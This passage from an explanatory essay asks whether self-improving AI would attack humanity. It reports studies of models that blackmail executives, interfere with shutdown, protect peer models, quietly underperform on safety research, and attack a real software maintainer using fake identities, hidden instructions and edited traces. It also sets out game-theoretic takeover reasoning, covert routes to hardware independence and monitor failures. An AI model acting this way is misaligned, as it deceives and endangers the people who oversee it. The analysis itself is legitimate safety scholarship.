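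Salib then asks in which order three abilities will appear: improving AI, seeing that a successor could be dangerous, and aligning a successor.

| Order of appearance | What the machine does | Salib's danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves at first, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
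| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

He considers the third order by far the most likely, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. In most of the dangerous orders, alignment is unusually easy, so people would probably solve it too. He predicts that progress will plateau for a while around human level, at least if the machines can influence it.

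#### Objections to Salib's argument

A machine doesn't need to be sure that its successor will share its goals before building it. *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* points out that the extra power of a successor that shares only some of the machine's goals may outweigh the risk. For example, a machine might expect to achieve 10% of what it wants if it stays as it is, 80% if it builds a successor with the same goals, and nothing if the successor's goals are different. Building the successor is then worthwhile if the chance of shared goals is above 12.5%. If developers are about to retire the machine, so that staying as it is would achieve only 1%, the threshold falls to 1.25%. This case is realistic because AI companies often replace their models.

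Even if 99 machines out of 100 refuse to build a successor, one reckless machine could still build one. Salib replies that machines may cooperate better than people, because they can show one another their code or predict the choices of exact copies. He also expected few machines to be capable of self-improvement at first. This expectation looks weaker than it did in 2024, because several companies now use AI heavily in research and each can run many copies.

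The machines Salib describes might even prevent people from improving AI, by corrupting data, planting bugs or producing false results. That could delay an intelligence explosion, but it would be an odd form of safety, because the systems would be secretly sabotaging their developers' work.

A machine that refuses to retrain could still be dangerous. In the takeover story from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable discovers that further training would change its goals and that it isn't clever enough to redesign itself by hand. Instead, it replaces the weights of its developer's next public model with its own design and gains influence through millions of conversations.

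Events since 2024 don't fit the predicted plateau well. AI does much of the coding at leading companies, and progress at Anthropic and OpenAI has sped up. Salib could fairly answer that current systems are not yet the independent, goal-directed machines he had in mind, but then his argument offers no reassurance about the stage when people direct the process and AI does most of the work.

#### What models choose for their successors

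*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that tested what language models do when they can influence how a successor is built. Base models left the successor to the human operator in 96% of cases and made it a continuation of themselves in 4%. The experiment also included variants trained to identify with something specific, such as their weights, their model family or their goal.

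When these variants could choose how much of a successor's training data would promote each kind of identity, they raised the share for their own kind to half the total in 67% to 88% of responses, depending on the variant. They favored this training only if the successor would actually carry on what they identified with. A variant that identified with its weights, for example, did not favor it for a successor with different weights that merely believed it was the same model. When a successor could carry on what they identified with, the variants made it their continuation about half the time, against the operator's instructions.

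The scenarios were artificial, and the researchers created the tendency on purpose, so the results don't show that commercial models have it. But they count against Salib's expectation, because once a model had something of its own to preserve, it often tried to reproduce itself instead of leaving the successor to others. The result for ordinary models is more reassuring, as long as developers don't give them such an identity by accident.

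The text that models learn from could affect whether their goals survive a redesign. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that what models read about AI during pretraining affects how well aligned they are. In one of its test questions, the model can align its successor with its own values while making evaluators think the successor follows the official rules. The question is based on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about a loss of control.

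### How traits pass from one model to the next

Models increasingly write training data for other models, which can pass on unintended traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this effect "subliminal learning". They told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the numbers alone. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

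Harmful traits also transferred. The researchers trained a model to write insecure code, which made it misaligned in other ways, and had it produce numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A copy of the original model trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with none for the original, a problem that inspecting the data would not have revealed.

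Transmission generally failed when the two models had different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this, and the main idea fits in a few lines. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount, Δ. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs shift by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that records how much each output depends on each weight. Now the student takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If training minimises the squared difference, the student's weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a positive number that depends on the step size. To see whether the student moved in the same direction as the teacher, multiply the two changes together:

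Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. This is true for any inputs, whether they are numbers or conversations about owls. The argument fails if the teacher and the student have different starting weights, because they then don't share the same J.

Whether a trait survives depends on the kind of redesign. A new harness or a faster chip can leave the weights unchanged, so most traits should remain. A successor that learns from its predecessor's output may inherit even hidden traits if both began with the same weights. A successor with a new architecture or different starting weights would mostly not inherit traits this way, and its makers would have to teach it good behaviour again. People therefore cannot count on good goals carrying over, but they can use such a redesign to stop a hidden fault from spreading.

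Passing on goals through data is also unreliable over many rounds. Zhang and colleagues describe "model collapse", in which models that learn from earlier models' output gradually lose variety. Values that a model rarely expresses might fade in the same way, though the research they cite concerns output quality rather than goals.

### Good behaviour in new situations

A successor will also meet situations that its training didn't cover, especially if it is more capable than any earlier system. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied how well good behaviour carries over to new situations in older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test in which the model itself faced fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about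 AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

Training directly on cases like those in the test worked less well. The model's score on that test improved, but it did no better in separate audits. A developer, or a machine choosing its own successor, would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the test alone.

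Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful in December 2026. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found some kinds of training that carry over and one that doesn't, while Lindsey was describing what often happens in practice.

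Both accounts give reason to doubt that a system's goals will persist without deliberate effort. They also suggest that developers can do better by teaching a model reasons as well as examples. But Kutasov's tests used models of roughly the same ability, so they can't show whether the effects of this training would last through several rounds of self-improvement.

### AI as its own alignment researcher

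If each successor needs new alignment work, people may be too slow to do it, and AI may have to help. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

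The agents had a clear advantage because somebody had already identified the failures and found ways to measure them, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try again. A successor's most dangerous flaw may be one that nobody has thought to measure.

When there is no score to go by, a researcher has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this judgment in models with TASTE, which is separate from the TasteVal test of experiment design. Models had to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would typically score within about five points of 50%, so the best model was only slightly better than chance, if it was better at all. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored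 close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

This is a small test, and experts often disagree about which research is promising. But judgement showed no sign of improving along with other abilities. On TasteVal, models had learned to choose experiments more efficiently than human experts. If both results hold up, AI could become much better at improving capabilities while remaining a poor judge of how to make its successors safe.

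#### Worse work on safety research

AI might also do alignment research worse than it can. In November 2026, OpenAI reported such a case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, described as safety research in one version and capabilities research in the other. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. It did not disclose that its work was worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the underperformance.

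OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some safety research involves unpleasant-sounding tasks, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring so that researchers can improve the monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. The fault was hiding the poor work, which could mislead people about whether a safety method worked.

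A machine that feared its successor, as Salib imagines, would presumably hold back on capabilities research. GPT-6 Astra did the reverse, so its behavior resembles the sabotage he described but does not support his theory. It is better evidence for unintended drift. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap between the two kinds of work. The gap grew during GPT-6 Astra's reinforcement learning, and OpenAI could not find the exact cause. A trait that matters for the safety of later models had changed under human supervision without anyone choosing it.

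#### Handing over one step at a time

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues for relying on AI anyway. Developers could run AI systems equivalent to 10,000 of the most competent and trustworthy researchers at ten times human speed, or 100,000 years of research every year. These systems would first align a successor only slightly more capable than themselves, much as people had just done. That successor would align the next, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence in one step.

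Small steps make each task easier, but the plan assumes that the first systems are trustworthy and that somebody can tell good alignment research from bad. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* objects that the more of this work people hand over to AI, the harder it is to know whether it is succeeding. The results from TASTE and GPT-6 Astra support the objection. A vast amount of research is of limited use if the judges are close to guessing, and a model that quietly did poor work could waste much of it.

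Conitzer cites Bowkis and colleagues (2026) on automated alignment research, which he describes as a popular idea among safety-minded people at or near the leading AI companies. He objects that people would still have to align the system that takes over, but he allows one possible exception. If the system could simulate human beings faithfully, it could keep consulting the simulations long after real people had lost track of what was happening. Such simulations don't exist, and Conitzer doubts they ever will. An imperfect simulation would rely on the AI's own learned picture of what people want, which is part of what people were trying to align.

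## Whether eliminating rivals would pay

If a redesign goes wrong and produces a machine whose goals conflict with people's, the machine could still work around people, bargain with them or put up with them. Omohundro's drives explain why it would want resources and continued operation, but they don't show that it would want these badly enough to attack, or that an attack would leave it better off than peace.

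### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) express part of the argument about drives mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study an agent in a world with a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, moves to a new state and collects the reward for that state. A reward function assigns a reward to every state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions so that the agent collects as much reward as possible.

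They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- V*(s, γ) is the total reward that an optimal policy would collect starting from s.
- R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it.
- E is the average over a range of possible reward functions.
- γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Near 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

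Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A machine that is permanently off stays in one state, where the reward averages ½, so its power is ½. A machine that could choose between two states to stay in would pick the one with the higher reward. The larger of two random numbers averages ⅔, so that machine's power would be ⅔.

The main theorems concern which actions are optimal. Suppose a machine can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is being switched off. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and the switched-off state has the highest reward in only six of them. In the other 18, the machine does best by staying on. Turner and colleagues proved that in many worlds of this kind, at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function make it optimal to avoid shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend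 To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to three-quarters for its small example. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

The proofs apply to agents that choose perfectly and can see the whole state of their world, but real systems choose imperfectly and can see only part of it. The results fit machines with long-range goals best, because later options are worth nothing to an agent that cares only about its next step. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs also count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although developers try to choose good ones.

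The theorems do not cover harm to others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else.

### From keeping options open to disempowering people

An agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument that machines would be hostile therefore has to show that they would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, not just that power would be useful to them.

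Thorstad doubts that the theorems support this. A tendency to avoid shutdown would make a machine that was already trying to take over hard to stop, but it doesn't explain why the machine would try.

He also shows how much the argument depends on counting states. Suppose developers replace the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the machine harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it offers more options than the rest of the machine's world, so most reward functions favour going there. Developers would then have an easy way to retire a dangerous machine. One natural reply is that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then the number of states is also a poor guide to how the agent would treat shutdown.

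The argument from rearranging rewards has a similar weakness. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. Training doesn't assign values at random either, and he thinks a superintelligence could learn enough about morality to avoid catastrophic ones. When he suggested to the language model GPT-4o that it could cure cancer faster by giving everyone tumours, it refused. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about how a far more capable agent would act when given a real opportunity. Still, Thorstad is right that the frequency of dangerous goals depends on training, which the theorems leave out.

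These objections weaken the counting argument more than they weaken the original argument about drives. In the earlier example of a machine working on a mathematical conjecture, ruling out a shutdown raised its chance of success from 81% to 90%, and that calculation considered only that one goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a more general argument of this kind, treating people's ability to override a machine as a disadvantage to the machine whatever its goal is. But it concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

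Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that a rational agent whose desires were random would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices open for later. Gallow finds no tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the results support Bostrom's fears weakly at best. The tendencies can conflict. For example, building a chip factory opens up later choices but makes the future harder to predict. In a reply to critics, Gallow called which tendency would be stronger "a pretty difficult question".

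Critics object that Gallow treats the value of each possible future as independent of the value of similar ones. Most real goals assign similar values to similar futures. A machine whose goal is to find mathematical proofs would probably favor most of the futures in which it has more computers. Gallow's result therefore shows that rationality alone doesn't make a machine seek resources, but many of the goals that companies might train into it could.

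A machine that wants power may not want it enough to kill for it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare it to a state, which can seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because it cares at least modestly about people elsewhere. But states also hold back because conquest is dangerous and expensive. Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the idea of power as an instrumental goal contains some truth but may predict little in general, though it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The dispute about what machines want therefore raises the question of how likely they would be to win a fight and what they would lose in one.

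### What an attack would cost

A machine that attacked people could lose, and might lose everything. Even if it won, the fighting would probably destroy some of what it wanted to take. People who saw defeat coming could destroy more of it on purpose, as retreating armies have burned their own crops. The machine would also lose the people it could have traded with.

A machine that cannot make its own hardware would be hurt most by losing the people who run the chip factories, power stations and mines. If a tenth of its chips failed every year and nobody replaced them, fewer than half would be left after seven years. Losing its electricity supply could stop the machine much sooner.

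A simple formula brings these considerations together. An attack pays only if

p · V − c > s · V

- p is the machine's chance of winning.
- V is the value to the machine of controlling everything.
- c is the cost of the attack.
- s is the share of V that the machine keeps if it coexists with people.

The formula assumes that a machine that loses gets nothing. The following numbers are invented, and they compare a machine that depends on human factories with one that makes its own chips:

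| | Dependent machine | Self-sufficient machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning (p) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Cost of attack (c) | 0.4V | 0.05V |
| Expected value of attacking | 0.1V | 0.85V |
| Value of coexistence | 0.3V | 0.3V |

Even if the two machines have identical goals, the self-sufficient one does better by attacking, while the dependent one does better by keeping the peace. But the dependent machine would also gain from attacking if its chance of winning rose above 70%.

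The result also depends on what the machine values. The self-sufficient machine would hold back if its goals counted the harm to people as a loss of more than 0.55V, so strong but imperfect concern for people could be enough. It would also hold back if it could get more than 85% of what it wanted by coexisting. Bostrom's machine that needs only 32 paperclips might be in that position, unless it kept seeking resources to be surer that it had counted them correctly.

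People's plans also affect the comparison. If the owners of the dependent machine are about to delete it, its share under coexistence falls to zero, so even an attack worth only 0.1V would be better. If the machine expects to become self-sufficient later, its best strategy is to cooperate until then and attack afterward. People who understood this would have a reason to act before it does.

### Why neither side might trust the other

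*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that mutual fear of this kind makes conflict the likely default, even though peace would usually be better for both sides. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each would get 40% on average from fighting. Any division that gave both sides more than 40% would be better than war, but neither side can bind itself to respect the division afterwards.

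The law treats an AI system as its owner's property, so the owner may delete or retrain it with the backing of the courts and police. A company would want to delete or retrain even a partly aligned system, because a better-aligned one is worth more. The company would get most of the benefit, while everyone else would share the risk of retaliation. A system that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first.

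Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game. In each cell, the AI's payoff comes first and humanity's second:

| | People attack | People hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI holds back | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AI scores higher by attacking whatever people do. If people attack, it gets 1,000 instead of 0, and if they don't, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. The same is true for people. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

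Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order depends mainly on the assumptions that a successful attacker gains a lot, that striking first is an advantage, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games could fit the situation. They also limit the argument to moderately powerful systems, because people can switch off today's systems and an overwhelmingly powerful machine would have little to fear from a fight.

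The AI's dependence on people for hardware would not by itself secure peace in this game. Suppose victory over peaceful people is worth only 2,500 to the AI, because winning would leave it with no source of new chips. The AI would then prefer peace as long as people did not attack. But people would still score higher by attacking, so the AI would expect an attack and attack too. Peace can last only if people also score higher by keeping it.

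Promising not to delete AI systems is an obvious first step. In Salib and Goldstein's example, people keep AI working for them but treat it well enough that its payoff from obeying is 1,500, while theirs is 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, which would give it 1,000. But if victory over a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is not enough to share, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and people need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone.

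The AI might not believe the promise, because people would have to give something up to keep it and could change the law later. If the AI is growing stronger, people also have a reason to attack while they still can. Political scientists call this the Thucydides trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's alarm at the rise of Athens. Rapid self-improvement would give people a stronger reason to attack early.

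### Whether trade could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Courts couldn't enforce a contract not to start a war, because the winner could destroy them, but they can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. Each trade leaves both sides slightly richer, and a war would end the trading. In their model a trade is worth 3 points to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking.

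This calculation gives future trades the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But discounting can also defeat the argument. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 points. The argument would then hold only if the trades were more valuable, or so frequent that the discount from one to the next was tiny.

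Trust remains a problem even when trade is worth more than war, because each side still does best to attack if it expects an attack. Suppose long-run peace is worth 6,000 points to each side and the other payoffs stay the same. A side then does better to hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If peace is worth 14,000, that threshold falls to 10%. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AI systems legal rights could help by showing that people intend to cooperate.

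Most studies link trade between countries with a lower risk of war. But those countries usually had something to offer each other over a long period. A machine better than people at everything might have no use for their work.

Comparative advantage is one reason eliminating rivals might not pay. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300. Similarly, a machine short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, so that it can use its computing time for more valuable work.

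The answer fails if the machine is short of something that people need to live, such as energy. A machine short of energy would have a reason to take the power supply for itself and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark". OpenAI's present shortage of electricity is therefore less comforting than a shortage of chips would be, since people don't need chips to live. A powerful machine might relieve the electricity shortage by developing new sources of energy, but it could also reduce its need for people by building robots.

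Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for this proposal. A machine could use its earnings to buy the research, robots and chips that would make a later attack easy. Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights could delay a war until people had no chance of winning it. They would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep secrets, and would forbid unsupervised improvement. But these rules work only if people can detect violations and the machine would lose more from the penalty than it would gain from the violation.

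### Several machines of similar strength

Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player. They think this could be realistic, because copies with the same goals might act together and the first very capable system might discourage investment in others. But if no company gets far ahead of the others, several self-improving machines with different goals could exist at once.

In a simple case of the earlier illustration, two self-sufficient machines each keep 0.3V under coexistence, and people keep the remaining 0.4V. Suppose one machine attacks people alone, with a 90% chance of beating them. If it wins, it then has to fight the other machine at even odds. The two fights together reduce its payoff by 0.25V. Its expected value is 0.9 × 0.5V − 0.25V, or 0.2V, which is less than the 0.3V it keeps by leaving people alone.

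Now suppose the machines attack together and agree to divide everything equally. If the chance of winning is still 90% and each loses 0.05V in the attack, each can expect 0.9 × 0.5V − 0.05V, or 0.4V, so the attack is now worthwhile for both.

A balance of power would therefore protect people only while the machines could not trust each other or each needed people more than it needed the other machine. Machines might trust each other more easily than people do if, as Bostrom and Salib suggest, they can inspect one another's goals or code. People have no code to inspect, so an agreement that prevented war among machines might exclude people.

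The balance might also be brief. If one machine began to improve much faster than the other, the slower one would have a reason to strike before it fell too far behind. A war between machines could kill many people even if neither side targeted them. But as long as people ran the chip factories, each machine would have a reason to protect its own suppliers, and people could refuse to supply the more dangerous one.

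### Taking over a supply chain

A machine that depends on human factories has more reason to keep the workers alive than to leave them free, because it could seize the factories and keep the staff working. Doing so would avoid much of the loss it would otherwise suffer from an attack. If that loss fell from 0.4V to 0.15V, the expected value of attacking would rise from 0.1V to 0.35V, slightly more than the value of coexistence.

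Seizing today's chip industry would be very difficult. Its essential companies are spread across several countries, so a threat against one could alert the rest. Specialists could work slowly, introduce faults or withhold what they know. Coercion can also drive away partners who weren't coerced. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the property of wealthy merchants. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones because they might never get their money back.

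Forced labour might not be permanent disempowerment as Sienicki and Sienicki define it, either, because workers who can stop the supply of chips still have a way to regain influence. But they would need to coordinate and might suffer terribly for trying.

Deception would take less effort than force. A machine could order chips, robots and generators through its owner or through front companies, and the suppliers might think it was just a good customer. It could also persuade a government that automated factories were vital for national security. People would then build what the machine needed to become independent of them, believing that they were strengthening their own position.

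### When machines could do without people

A machine would lose little by attacking if it were self-sufficient in hardware. It could reach that point before it could replace every worker, because its supplies would only have to last until its own factories were running. If it could build a complete supply chain in eight years and had enough supplies for ten, it might already be independent enough to attack. But it would have to manage with fewer chips each year. If 10% of the remaining chips failed each year, 43% would be left after eight years.

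Forecasts of human-level AI are not estimates of when machines will reach this point, because they concern AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work, and such a system would still need somebody to build the robots, mines, power stations and fabs. Salib and Goldstein report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects human-level AI before 2029, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gives it an even chance by 2030. In a survey of thousands of AI researchers, the combined estimate was a 50% chance by 2047.

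That construction could take years, and Davidson and colleagues expect fully automated chip production to come last. Self-sufficiency could therefore come well after human-level AI, unless AI finds much faster ways to build factories.

People could also try to deter an attack by making sure it would harm the attacker. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked. They think this would hurt AI much more than people, since most ordinary computing uses other hardware. But such a system could go off by mistake, and a machine planning an attack would try to disable it first. It would also stop working as a deterrent once the machine had factories that the system couldn't reach.

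It should at least be easier to notice that machines are becoming self-sufficient than that their goals have changed. Robots would have to repair complicated equipment without human help, and chip factories would have to run without staff. Stockpiles and orders placed through front companies would be easier to hide than these developments.

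## How present AI systems behave when threatened or opposed

Researchers cannot yet observe whether a machine would fight the people who make its chips or live with them, but they can test how current models respond when somebody plans to replace them, switch them off or block their work. Some models have responded with blackmail or sabotage, and in July 2026 one attacked a real software project during a test. What this implies about more capable systems depends on why the models did it.

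### Blackmail and shutdown tests in 2025

For *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was about to have the model replaced and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

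In this version, the company's plans also conflicted with a goal the researchers had given the model. Either the conflict or the threat of replacement was enough to make some models blackmail the executive, and models almost never did so when neither was present. Some blackmailed him even when the replacement would pursue the same goal, so they weren't acting only to protect that goal.

The main criticism is that the scenario steers the model towards blackmail. It contains a secret, a deadline and few other options, and a system trained on human stories may just continue the plot. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged this problem, but one of their results seems to count against the criticism. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. If it had just been continuing a story, it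 would have had less reason to avoid blackmail in a test.

Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* in May 2026 that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had used blackmail in this evaluation. The scenario was well known by then, so the better results may not mean that the models behave better in other situations.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) at the non-profit Palisade Research gave models short mathematics problems, then warned them that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

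Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind objected in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the model had received two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it stopped interfering. Palisade then tested more models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, and some interfered even though the instructions explicitly forbade it. The rates of interference varied greatly with the prompt's wording, including how strongly it suggested that the model's survival was at stake. Ambiguity therefore explains much of the original result, though probably not all of it.

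### Models that protect other models

Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models would protect each other from shutdown in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, tasks that could lead to another AI being shut down. Nobody asked the models to protect it, and their only information about it was how it had treated them in the past. Some introduced deliberate errors into their work, tampered with the shutdown or copied the other model's weights. Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of an uncooperative peer about 15% of the time, and of a cooperative one almost always.

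A prompt that describes a helpful colleague cues the model to act as a loyal friend, which could explain much of the difference between those two figures. It explains the 15% less convincingly. Either way, the result counts against plans to use one AI to watch another, and against the hope that several machines would keep one another in check.

### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

All of those scenarios were fictional, but on 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, discovered that models in one of its tests had been acting against real people. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes a challenge in which AI agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

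In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. It also left hidden instructions meant for other people's AI coding tools. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving the system and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

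AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the challenge, which involved seven models, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

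AISI found no resulting harm, but it said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were alert. It also accepted part of the responsibility, because it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people and a misconfigured prompt led some of them to believe that no permitted solution existed. This can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs Mythos 5 acted this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

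Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October alongside AISI's investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

A month earlier, Anthropic had assessed four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic considered the incidents serious but was somewhat reassured that the models had pursued no goals beyond the exercise, had not coordinated with other agents and had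 not tried to hide what they had done. Only the first of these is clearly true of the AISI incident, in which an agent left messages for others and Mythos 5 disguised its earlier activity.

### Whether Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was real

In its chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it acts, Mythos 5 described the real people it was attacking as "personas" in the test. If it had really believed this, the incident would be mainly a failure of AISI's set-up. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the belief was sincere in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet connection.

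Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their earlier work and continue from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After each set of changes, they let the model continue its task and separately asked it about the maintainer.

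After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually wrote that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway when it continued the task. With all 16 additions, it attacked in all 25 runs, which suggests a true rate of at least about 89%. Adding a section that explicitly prohibited attacks made them much less frequent, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its answers cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In about a third of its answers, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer had to be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. Occasionally it cited its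 own earlier posts as evidence. Across all the models, every clearly invalid argument that the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive is completing the task. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic, which did, found no single root cause. Examples of biased reasoning appeared during training but did not become more common as training went on.

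Anthropic's work on the software package incident supports the diagnosis. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when they saw the original run's observations one at a time, without the preceding work. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models said they were in a simulation. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

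One of Anthropic's newer monitoring programs, which reads the chain of thought for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the software package attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as unreal. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

### How newer models behaved

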